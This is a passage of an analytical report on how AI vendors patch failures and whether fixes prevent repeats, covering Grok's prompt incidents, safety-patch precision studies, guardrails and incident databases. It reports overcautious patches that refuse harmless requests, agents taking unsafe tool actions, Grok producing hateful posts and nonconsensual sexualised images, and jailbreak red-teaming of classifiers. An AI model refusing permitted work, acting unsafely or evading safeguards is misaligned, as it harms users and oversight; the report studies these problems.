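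*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that talk of declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after the release of Claude 4.1. Some users insisted they were still getting bad answers after Anthropic had closed its incidents. Reddit posts can't show whether they were right, but a vendor that dismissed such reports would lose one of its best ways to find silent faults.

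### Grok's two prompt failures

In May 2025, xAI tightened control over who could edit Grok's system prompt. In July, a code update gave Grok obsolete instructions, and the May controls may not have covered such updates.

In the early hours of 14 May, an unauthorised change to the prompt led Grok to make claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. The company reversed it, promised extra checks on employees' changes to the prompt, and began publishing its prompts on GitHub. The Decoder (2025) points out that in February xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for the instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump.

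The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The next morning, xAI saw Grok posting antisemitic messages and tested the revived instructions to find the harmful ones. Engadget quotes the three that xAI identified, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people "who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that Grok had followed hateful threads instead of refusing to join in.

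The May repair would have helped in July only if xAI's extra checks had covered the code that supplies instructions as well as edits to the prompt. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI changed the public prompt over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Publishing the prompt had some value, because anyone could have read the new instruction days before the incident, but it did not prevent the failure. The new instruction also makes xAI's explanation less complete, since it and the obsolete code may both have contributed.

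The July repair was also uneven. xAI removed the permission for politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt, but The Decoder found a similar permission, for well-supported claims, in Grok 4's prompt. Grok 4 then developed a related fault. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral joke about "MechaHitler", the name Grok had called itself during the July incident. Willison (2025) records that xAI responded by editing the prompt again to tell Grok not to rely on the stated beliefs of earlier versions. Grok's old posts, and what other people had written about it, were still online after the faulty code was removed.

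### How imperfect repair changes the arithmetic

Companies write postmortems about the changes that went wrong, so case histories can't show how often repairs fail. Software engineers have studied the question for decades, using mathematical models and counts of faulty fixes.

The usual starting point is the Goel–Okumoto model, which Nagaraju, Pritchard and colleagues, in *Trade-off Assessment between Model Adequacy and Complexity*, compare with several extensions:

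m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

In this formula, m(t) is the expected number of faults that developers have found by time t, a is the number they would eventually find, and b is the rate at which they find each remaining fault. Developers remove each fault when they find it, which makes further failures less likely. At time t, a·e^(−bt) faults remain and cause b·a·e^(−bt) failures per unit of time. Suppose a program has 100 faults and b is 0.1 per week. It fails about 10 times in the first week, but by the tenth week the rate has fallen to 3.7 a week.

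The model assumes that every repair works at once and adds no new fault. To relax this, let β be the average number of new faults per repair. The formula becomes:

m(t) = (a/(1 − β))·(1 − e^(−(1−β)bt))

If β is 0.2, the first 100 repairs add 20 faults, repairing those adds 4, and so on. The total is 100/(1 − 0.2), or 125 repairs. The table compares this with perfect repair of the same invented program.

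| Week | Faults found, perfect repair | Faults remaining | Faults found, β = 0.2 | Faults remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 | 37 | 69 | 45 |
| 20 | 86 | 14 | 100 | 20 |
| 30 | 95 | 5 | 114 | 9 |
| Eventually | 100 | 0 | 125 | 0 |

The program still improves, as it does whenever β is below 1, but more slowly. By week 30, the developers have made 19 more repairs and have nearly twice as many faults left.

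A record of failures alone can't show whether fixes are adding new faults. A program with 100 initial faults, a detection rate per fault of b = 0.1 and an average of β = 0.2 new faults per fix has the same expected failure curve as one with 125 initial faults, b = 0.08 and fixes that add no faults. When Nagaraju and colleagues fitted models with and without new faults to a record of 136 failures, the two models fitted equally well. To know whether they are clearing old faults or adding new ones, developers must trace each fault to the change that introduced it.

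The model also assumes stable use. If use of the invented program tripled in week 10, failures would jump from 3.7 to 11 a week, more than at the start, even though nearly two thirds of the original faults had gone. The failure rate per task would be unchanged, but the program would be doing three times as many tasks. The assumption can fit badly even in an ordinary software record. When Nagaraju and colleagues let the detection rate change once, the squared error of the fit fell by about two thirds.

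*Software reliability* describes an experiment in which some faults caused failures far more often than others. Suppose 10 faults cause 10 failures a year each, and another 90 cause one failure every ten years each. Repairing the first 10 would prevent 100 failures a year, while repairing the other 90 would prevent only 9. If those 90 repairs added 18 faults that each caused one failure a year, users would see 9 more failures a year than if the 90 faults had been left alone.

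Research at IBM reached a similar conclusion in 1984. Most of the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing a few frequent faults found early, and fixes sometimes introduced new design errors. For code that had already been used heavily, the typical user did better to repair most faults only after running into them.

### Measured rates of faulty fixes

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs that had appeared after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of those fixes were incorrect and affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which parts of a program run. Developers who had never touched the relevant files made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

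*Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, adds that almost half of the mistakes could cause problems such as crashes, corrupted data or security holes. It attributes the mistakes to tight deadlines and a narrow focus on the reported bug, both typical of hotfixes. It also quotes the software researcher Capers Jones's estimate that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs.

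Jones's figures are closer to β than those of Yin and colleagues, who counted incorrect fixes, which can include repairs that left the original bug in place but added no new one. With β at 7%, 100 initial faults would require about 108 repairs, so faulty fixes would be more a nuisance than a reason to stop patching. But some sequences of repairs are longer than this average suggests. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues examined cases in which repairing one regression, a feature that used to work and then broke, accidentally caused another.

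These rates are a reasonable first guess for the harness and the serving infrastructure, which are ordinary software. Claude Code's caching bug resembled those in the operating-system study, since it involved a rare state and several interacting components. But people wrote the fixes in that study, and AI now writes many repairs. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) gave six models 542 programming tasks and asked for successive changes over eight turns. All six broke behaviour that had been correct, and later turns rarely restored it. Most of the losses came early, especially when the requests concerned error handling or a wider range of inputs. The requests added new requirements rather than asking for repairs. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so the results may overstate the problem for today's best models.

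For system prompts and weights, the comparison is much weaker because there may be no separate fault to remove. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined cases where an older version of Google's Gemini Flash correctly judged whether a document answered a search query and a newer version got it wrong. The kinds of error depended heavily on the prompt. With one prompt, 31.3% of the errors came from giving too much weight to one specific aspect. The same update could therefore improve results for one customer and be a faulty fix for another, and a single value of β could not describe both. This also applies to patches meant to make a model safer. A rollback such as OpenAI's with GPT-4o avoids part of the difficulty, because engineers can restore an old version without finding the fault.

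A vendor could measure its own rate of harmful changes by recording how many changes it ships and how many it later reverses or repairs. Anthropic's April postmortem identifies three harmful changes but does not give the total number that Anthropic made to Claude Code in those weeks. Without that total, readers can't calculate the rate, which would be 10% if there were 30 changes and 1% if there were 300.

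## How precisely do safety patches remove the failures they target?

Safety patches usually stop most of the failures they target, but many also block harmless requests, and ordinary tests can miss this. The best production guardrails seem much more precise than experimental patches, although the evidence comes mainly from the companies that built the guardrails.

A safety patch can be too narrow or too broad. Suppose a chatbot has explained how to pick a neighbour's lock, and its vendor patches it to refuse. The patch is too narrow if the chatbot still answers when someone asks in French or misspells a word, and too broad if the chatbot now also refuses to explain how locksmiths train. A vendor that tests only the reported request will not notice either problem.

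### What PatchBench measured

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake. They started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. After removing duplicates and weak examples, they gave the remaining 15,314 prompts to eight open models. A classifier identified 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the prompt asked. Another model helped rank these by how harmful they were. The researchers then read the top 200 for each model and kept 50 for each, giving 400 confirmed failures. About three quarters concerned weapons or cyberattacks, and the rest crime, fraud and abuse.

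For each failure, a language model wrote 29 neighbouring prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants of the original prompt: ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. Of the ten harmless prompts, five copied the original's structure and five reused its most alarming words in an innocent question. A model with a precise patch would refuse the original and its 19 variants but still answer the ten harmless prompts.

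All four patches in the study used activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The simplest method, AST, adds the same push towards refusal to every prompt:

h′ = h + αr

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text at one layer of the model, r is a direction associated with refusing, and α is the strength of the push along r. Researchers find r by comparing the model's internal signals when the same prompt is followed by a refusal and by an agreement. CAST adds the push only when h resembles the signals that harmful prompts produce. AdaSteer varies the push for each prompt and adds a second push that counteracts the first on harmless prompts. AlphaSteer calculates a correction that should be almost zero for harmless prompts.

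In the table, the first figure is the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless neighbours it accepted. The last row is a check on a much larger model, with 109 billion parameters.

| Model | No patch | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
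| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 79.7 / 74.8 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 |

On Gemma 4B, AST raised correct refusals of harmful prompts from 18.2% to 87.1% but cut acceptance of similar harmless prompts from 98.8% to 28.4%. For a typical failure, that meant refusing about 13 more of the 20 harmful prompts but accepting about seven fewer of the ten harmless ones. AlphaSteer was far more precise on Qwen 3B, where the model correctly refused 92.5% of harmful prompts and accepted 94.2% of harmless ones.

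A vendor needs to test both a patched model's acceptance of harmless neighbours and its general capability, because each test can miss damage that the other detects. On Llama 8B, CAST cut acceptance of harmless neighbours by 26.3 points but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by only 0.07 points. With AdaSteer, Mistral 7B still accepted 96% of harmless neighbours but lost 11.85 points on MMLU. Even AlphaSteer's good result on Qwen 3B came with a loss of 4.88 points on MMLU.

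The needless refusals can also be hard for users to predict. AlphaSteer made Llama 8B refuse few innocent questions that contained alarming words, but many that were structured like harmful questions. Users who had mentioned nothing dangerous would have little idea why the model refused.

No method was best on every model. AST did the most damage to harmless requests on all four small models. On Llama-4-Scout it did almost the least, but its protection was weaker. AlphaSteer did the most damage on Llama-4-Scout, although it had done the least on three of the four small models. A vendor therefore can't assume that a patch that was precise on one model will be precise on another.

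These results don't measure how often vendors' own patches misfire. The main tests used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial models, and vendors may use retraining or separate classifiers instead of steering. Each method also produced one general patch per model, so the study did not test a narrow fix for a single reported prompt. The scores seem reasonably sound. The classifier that identified refusals agreed with human reviewers on 92.6% of 202 sampled answers, and the average results changed little when a different model wrote the neighbours.

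The harmless neighbours were also deliberately close to dangerous requests, and questions like them may be rare in ordinary use. If one request in 1,000 were this close, the 70-point loss on Gemma 4B would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 0.07 percentage points. But most of those refusals would go to the same people, such as nurses who ask about overdoses or security staff who ask about malware.

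### Policy patches

The stopgap that Arif and colleagues proposed in November 2025 is a learned prefix they call a policy patch. They train it first to reproduce a safer model's answers, then to favor those answers over the original model's unsafe ones. For Llama 2, this took about 1.7 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 96 to train the safer model. The patch is a 4.71 MB file, while the full model is about 13 GB.

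The patches greatly reduced the failures they targeted. Before patching, Llama 2 gave at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts to 99.2% of a set of difficult prompts. The patch lowered this to 12.5%, while telling the model to generate safe responses lowered it only to 83.1%. In a separate test of 320 harmful requests, patches cut the rate of unsafe answers from about 70% to zero in three models.

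That second test also measured fluency, but it included no harmless requests, so a model that politely refused everything would have scored just as well. The gender bias results may show the same problem. A patch cut the share of Vicuna's sentences containing gendered words from 31% to zero. But in two published examples, about a friend who likes grey and a friend who likes collecting, the patched model gave almost the same description of someone "very social and outgoing" who enjoys travelling. Two examples can't show how common this was, but a bias score would not detect it.

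Patches can also interfere with one another. In another experiment on Llama 2, a toxicity patch cut the share of prompts that drew a toxic reply from 100% to 43%. Arif and colleagues then tried three ways of adding protection against gender bias. The share rose to 58% when they trained the same patch further with some of the old toxicity examples mixed in, to 83% when they kept the first patch and trained a second one alongside it, and to 100% when they averaged two separate patches. They still conclude that vendors can combine patches by simple concatenation, which these figures hardly support. A vendor that tested only its latest fix would not notice that an old fault had returned.

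### Repairing answers instead of blocking them

RAIL Guard, a system from the company Responsible AI Labs, is designed to repair unsafe answers, whereas most guardrails discard them. It scores an answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability. If the overall score is below 7, a model rewrites the answer using an explanation of what was wrong, and the system scores it again, for up to three rounds.

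Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested their company's system on 4,276 answers from four commercial models, of which 426 failed by scoring below 7. When failed answers were discarded and generated again, 49.1% passed. When a safety-tuned model rewrote them with feedback, 96.9% passed, but their usefulness, as judged by another model, fell by 22.3%. When the original model rewrote them, usefulness did not fall, but only 60.3% passed.

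The original model failed to bring 169 answers up to standard, and 21 of these (12.4%) ended up worse than before, or about 5% of all the answers it tried to repair. The headline success rate of 96.9% also needs some caution, because the same system wrote the feedback and marked the results, and the study did not compare the system's scores with human experts' judgements.

RAIL Guard can also check what an AI agent is about to do with its tools. In 1,600 simulated runs without a guardrail, agents took unsafe actions 10.6% of the time. When RAIL Guard checked each action and helped the agent revise its plan, this fell by a third, to 7.1%, and agents completed as many tasks as before. That is a useful reduction, but most of the unsafe actions remained. In system administration, one of the two most dangerous areas, the rate was still 16.5%.

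The best type of check depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 2.4% of runs when the guardrail checked only its text, but in 6.8% when the guardrail checked its proposed actions. For GPT-5.2, checking actions worked better. As with steering, replacing the model could change how well an existing guardrail works.

### How shadow deployment tests an update

Engineers can't write test prompts for everything users will ask. In a shadow deployment, they run the old and new versions of a guardrail on the same live requests, but only the old version's decisions affect users. They then look at the requests on which the two versions' decisions differ.

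*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* describes how Cisco, a networking and security company, uses this method. Engineers first run the new version on a large store of past prompts, compare its decisions with the current version's, and correct systematic errors. They then run the shadow test, and if the new version catches enough attacks without too many false alarms, Cisco gradually moves customers to it. The process takes several days to weeks, so in an emergency Cisco relies on its faster signatures, for which the shadow test is optional.

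Measuring a guardrail's precision requires checking which blocked requests were really attacks, not just counting the blocks. Because attacks are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the guardrail seldom blocks a harmless request. Suppose it checks a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. If it catches 95 attacks and blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, it will block about 500 harmless requests, and 84% of its blocks will be mistakes.

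A shadow test also can't show how people will respond, because nothing changes for them during the test. Attackers have no reason to try to get around a guardrail that isn't blocking them. Engineers also can't learn whether users would trust the service more and check its answers less with the guardrail active. In its account, Cisco doesn't say how many bad updates its process has caught, so the case for shadow deployment rests mainly on its logic, which is sound.

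### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the best evidence that a vendor can make a guardrail both stronger and more precise. Its Constitutional Classifiers block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes rules about acceptable and unacceptable content, uses Claude to generate many examples of each, and trains classifiers on them. The first version was a precaution rather than a patch, but later changes dealt with the same problems that patches have.

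Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early prototype that withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to defeat it but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing. The paper reports that an improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7%, and refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. In a week-long public test, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking the improved system. Four got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and one found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field.

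*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then improved the design in stages. The old classifiers assessed requests and answers separately. The new ones assess them together, which makes it easier to recognise a harmful answer that looks innocent on its own. This took more computation, so Anthropic added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the main classifier. In the final version, the first check is a small detector that reads Claude's internal signals but, unlike activation steering, does not alter them. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic during a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025.

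| Version | Serious vulnerabilities per million test queries | Production requests refused | Added computing cost (previous version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Reads requests and answers together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Adds a cheap first check | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Reads Claude's internal signals | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version did better than the previous one on all three measures, and it used far less computing power. Refusals fell by about a third on the comparable figures in the table. Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a fall of 87%, but that compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, which was an uncertain estimate from 5,000 conversations.

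The improvement in protection is also less certain than it looks. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the previous version and one in 198,000 queries to the final version. If the two were equally vulnerable, chance alone would favour the final version by at least this much about one time in seven. Still, testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the main testing programme had found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

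A refusal rate of one request in 2,000 is very low, but it is an average over all of Claude's users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the detector of internal signals, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did. Chemists and biologists may therefore be refused more often than average. A set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, like PatchBench's, would help measure this.

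### The limits on Grok's image editing

In January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image editing in steps, but after each restriction people could still produce similar images in other ways. A new feature had let people on the social network X alter photographs, and many used it to undress the women and children in them. At the peak, users made thousands of these images an hour in Grok's public replies, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026). *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account on X that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes.

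By 9 January, only paying subscribers could create or edit images through Grok on X. The restriction made users easier to identify but did not stop subscribers from making the same images. TechSpot pointed out that the separate Grok app remained open to non-paying users. Critics called the decision "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

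On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this applied to every user on X, including subscribers. X also blocked the creation of new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but according to DW, only in places where such images were illegal. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block was not yet working.

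*Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that an overwhelming majority of a mid-January sample of users' Grok content showed nudity or sexual activity. We can't tell from that figure alone how many of the images showed real people who had not agreed to them.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after the new limits. The chatbot still produced sexualised images of people, even when the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent. But Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the same flood of images.

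The problem continued in some form for months. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on the Grok platform. Hosting old images is a different fault from making new ones, and a block on editing would not remove the old images. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, also investigated Grok and was still publishing updates on the case in October (Ofcom, 2026).

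The restrictions probably spared many people from seeing altered pictures of themselves in public replies. But outsiders had used those replies to count the abuse, and they can't count images made in private chats. The fall in visible images may therefore overstate the fall in the total number made.

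## What do incident databases show about fixes and repeat failures?

Public incident databases show that similar AI failures keep happening, but they can't show whether companies' fixes make repeats rarer. The databases' editors work mainly from news stories, which seldom include when a company changed its system or how much people were using it. The best-documented repeat failure is the use of chatbot-invented legal citations in court. The number of known cases grew twentyfold in 18 months and may now be falling, but the data can't show how much of either change came from the models themselves.

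### How the databases collect cases

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database on the model of aviation, where specialist investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents so the whole industry can learn from them. Richards, Benn and Zilka point out in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that AI has no such investigators. Instead, people submit published reports through a web form, and editors review them and group those about the same event into one incident. Nearly all the reports are in English.

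The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository works similarly. The OECD's monitor collects cases from news media worldwide almost as soon as the stories appear. The last column of the table shows the number of entries that Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues imported for *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026).

| Database | How cases arrive | What counts | Entries imported |
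|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions that editors review | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | 1,200 |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions that editors review | A public event that causes or could cause harm | 1,478 |
| OECD monitor | Continuous monitoring of news media | Harm that has happened, plus "hazards" that could lead to harm | 7,027 |

These are minimum sizes, since the databases keep growing. The AI Incident Database had 962 incidents in March 2025, so 1,200 is an increase of about a quarter. Adding the three totals would count some events twice. For example, both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor include a New York case in which lawyers cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT.

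The databases also lack a common unit. In the AI Incident Database, a single Tesla crash is one incident, and so is an investigation which found that TikTok's recommendations led new users to false claims about the war in Ukraine. The TikTok fault could affect anyone who signed up, but it adds no more to the total than the crash does. If TikTok fixed the fault and it came back, editors could either open a new incident or add reports to the old one. An incident can have from one to 58 reports. A lawsuit against Walmart in which the plaintiffs' lawyers cited invented cases has 11.

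### Why a rising count doesn't mean a rising failure rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on more than how often systems fail:

C = N·p·v

N is the number of tasks and p is the failure rate per task, as in the earlier harm accounting. C is the number of recorded incidents, and v is the share of failures that somebody notices, reports and enters in the database.

Suppose that use of an AI system quadruples, its failure rate halves, and the share of failures that are recorded rises from 2% to 3%. The number of recorded failures triples, although each task is half as likely to fail. If journalists then lose interest and the recorded share drops to 0.5%, the number of recorded failures falls to half its original level, although the system still fails twice as often in total as it did at the start.

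Incident databases that rely on the press tend to miss repeat failures, which would show that a fix hadn't worked. Richards and colleagues note that the media favour surprising or controversial incidents. The first lawyers to cite cases that ChatGPT had invented became famous, but the press is unlikely to cover the two-thousandth person to do so.

Editorial effort varies too. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit a single report, while a few have submitted hundreds. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for reports on an incident when they ran out of time or new articles added nothing interesting. The database also runs a leaderboard to encourage submissions. The OECD's monitor has nearly six times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, probably more because of how each collects cases than because of how AI systems behave.

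### What companies and courts did about the incidents

Popchanovska and colleagues took one news article for each of their 9,705 entries and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list every action taken in response to the incident. The model found at least one action in 6,902 articles. A formatting error lost nine of these, and the model sorted the remaining 6,893 using a taxonomy of 32 response types, with up to five types per entry. The table shows the lowest and highest shares across the three databases.

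| Response | Share of classified entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% | Lawsuits, prosecutions, regulators' orders |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% | Internal reviews, searches for the root cause |
| Restriction of the system | 19.5–25.2% | Disabling a feature, pausing use in one country |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3.3–4.4% | Publicly rejecting responsibility |

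The percentages leave out the 2,803 entries in which the model found no response, some of which weren't about an AI incident. As a share of all imported entries, investigations drop to 40% in the AI Incident Database, 27% in AIAAIC and 19% in the OECD's monitor.

The ranking partly reflects what reaches the press. Lawsuits are public, but a company may retrain a model or edit a system prompt without telling anyone. Popchanovska and colleagues therefore expect their figures to overstate legal action and understate engineering fixes. Denial is probably more common than the table shows, because a company that stays silent seldom makes the news.

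A more basic limit, which the study stresses, is that it recorded the responses journalists reported but did not test whether anyone carried them out or whether they prevented a recurrence. In one of the study's cases, the technology site CNET had to correct more than half of its AI-written articles and told staff in January that it would stop using AI to write them. By February, it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

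Some of the labels are also wrong. One entry concerned a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. GPT-5-mini labelled it as a restriction, but the restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated tool for summarising news. When another model checked 375 extracted actions against the original articles, it judged 86.7% faithful. Most of the others had lost a qualification or an attribution, which can make a promised repair look like a finished one. Because the researchers used only one article per entry, they would miss a repair or a relapse that became known later.

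Richards and colleagues studied a narrower kind of response, in which the company responsible publicly acknowledges an incident. Editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged reports of such responses since 2023. They had tagged 163 of the database's 4,743 reports, covering 48 of its 962 incidents. Richards and colleagues read the tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition of an official response. Many described how victims, parents or legislators had reacted. In others, a company answered a journalist's questions, often by blaming someone else. For example, the maker of an algorithm that predicted sepsis less accurately than advertised pointed out that its customers could adjust the model.

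That left five official responses. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release, and a security company's report on a patrol robot that collided with a toddler. The companies promised to learn from their failures but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. Anthropic's postmortems on Claude are unusually informative by comparison.

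The two studies are compatible because they count different things. Popchanovska and colleagues include any investigation that a journalist mentions, whoever conducts it, while the tag is meant for a company's own public statement. Richards and colleagues also found that responses were less common where they would be most useful, when the same company had built and deployed the system and could usually repair the fault itself. Such cases made up 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response.

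### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity would stop other lawyers from making the same mistake, but others still made it.

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about material invented by AI, is the fullest record of what followed. Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started it in April 2025 and finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He does not try to track every false citation, so the list omits any that nobody noticed.

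The list had 116 cases in late May 2025. It had about 712 by the end of December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But the number of cases per quarter has fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth.

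Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the fall, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Lee (2026), a barrister, is less reassured in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Lee knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but the British list has since reached 100 entries, some of them only suspected uses of AI.

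The recent fall may be partly an illusion, because Charlotin keeps finding old cases. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390. If they include every 2026 case on the list, the other 944 cases date from before 2026. The list contained 232 fewer at the end of December 2025, so late discoveries would have raised the count for those years by about a third. The third quarter of 2026 is only 19% below the first, and a similar increase could remove most or all of that difference. Courts also rule weeks or months after a filing, so even a real fall would reflect the models people were using when they filed.

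The best evidence on how often models invent citations comes from Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Researchers at the university's technology policy centre gave the same set of about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but performance later declined by a statistically significant amount, with GPT-5.1 inventing 6.57% of its citations. OpenAI has since released several newer models, so the current rate may differ.

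Even if a model invents few of its citations, many of its documents can contain an invented case. The models in the test gave about ten citations per document on average. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being invented, about half of the documents would contain at least one invented case. The researchers found that newer models cite more cases per document, and with 20 citations the share would rise to about three quarters. A model could therefore invent a smaller share of its citations and still produce more documents with invented cases.

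Legal research companies have tried to fix the problem by having the model look up real documents before it answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. We can't compare these rates with the Princeton figure, which is a share of citations rather than questions. But lawyers who trusted these tools completely would have made mistakes.

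*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students who work at firms over the summer, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Recorded cases rose much faster over a similar period. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on Charlotin's list that involved lawyers and found 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October.

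The number of lawyers using AI can't have risen fifteenfold in 2025 if most were already using it by that summer. But the survey doesn't measure how many filings each person drafted with AI, and that number could have grown much faster. The survey also leaves out people who represent themselves. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, and there are no comparable figures on their AI use.

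| Possible cause | Rise in recorded cases in 2025 | Fall during 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of AI use | Probably contributed | Unlikely, if use kept growing |
| Models' rate of invention | Unlikely to explain a fifteenfold rise | Possible |
| Users' checking | Unknown | Possible, after many publicised fines |
| Detection by courts and Charlotin | Probably contributed | Probably explains part of it |

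The data therefore make a few explanations unlikely but can't distinguish among the rest. If detection has stayed the same and use has grown, invented citations have become rarer per filing, which would support the rival view that fixes simply make AI safer. But the number of recorded cases could also have fallen because courts have grown tired of writing about the problem or because Charlotin hasn't yet found the latest cases.

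Fixes could also make the remaining errors harder to notice, which is closer to the worry about hidden dependence. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes include both fake cases and arguments that subtly hurt the client. An opponent can expose a fake case by searching for it, but a weak argument built on real cases is harder to spot. If a fix removes only the fake cases, lawyers lose an obvious warning to check the rest, and Charlotin's list would shrink faster than the harm from AI mistakes.

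The recorded responses suggest that courts have mostly tried to change users' behavior. Popchanovska and colleagues traced five database entries about invented citations, from cases in New York, Utah and California. Judges imposed fines and ordered lawyers to pay costs, and one firm dismissed the clerk who had drafted the filing. No restriction on the AI tool appears in the entries. Vendors may have made changes anyway, since they rarely announce them, but nobody could use these entries to test whether a vendor's fix worked.

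Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty when they can check everything instead of relying on judges or journalists to notice errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that at least 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of these, so a list of known cases would have badly understated the problem. A similar audit of court filings before and after a change to a legal tool would be much more informative than a longer list of lawyers who were caught.

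### What a test of recurrence would need

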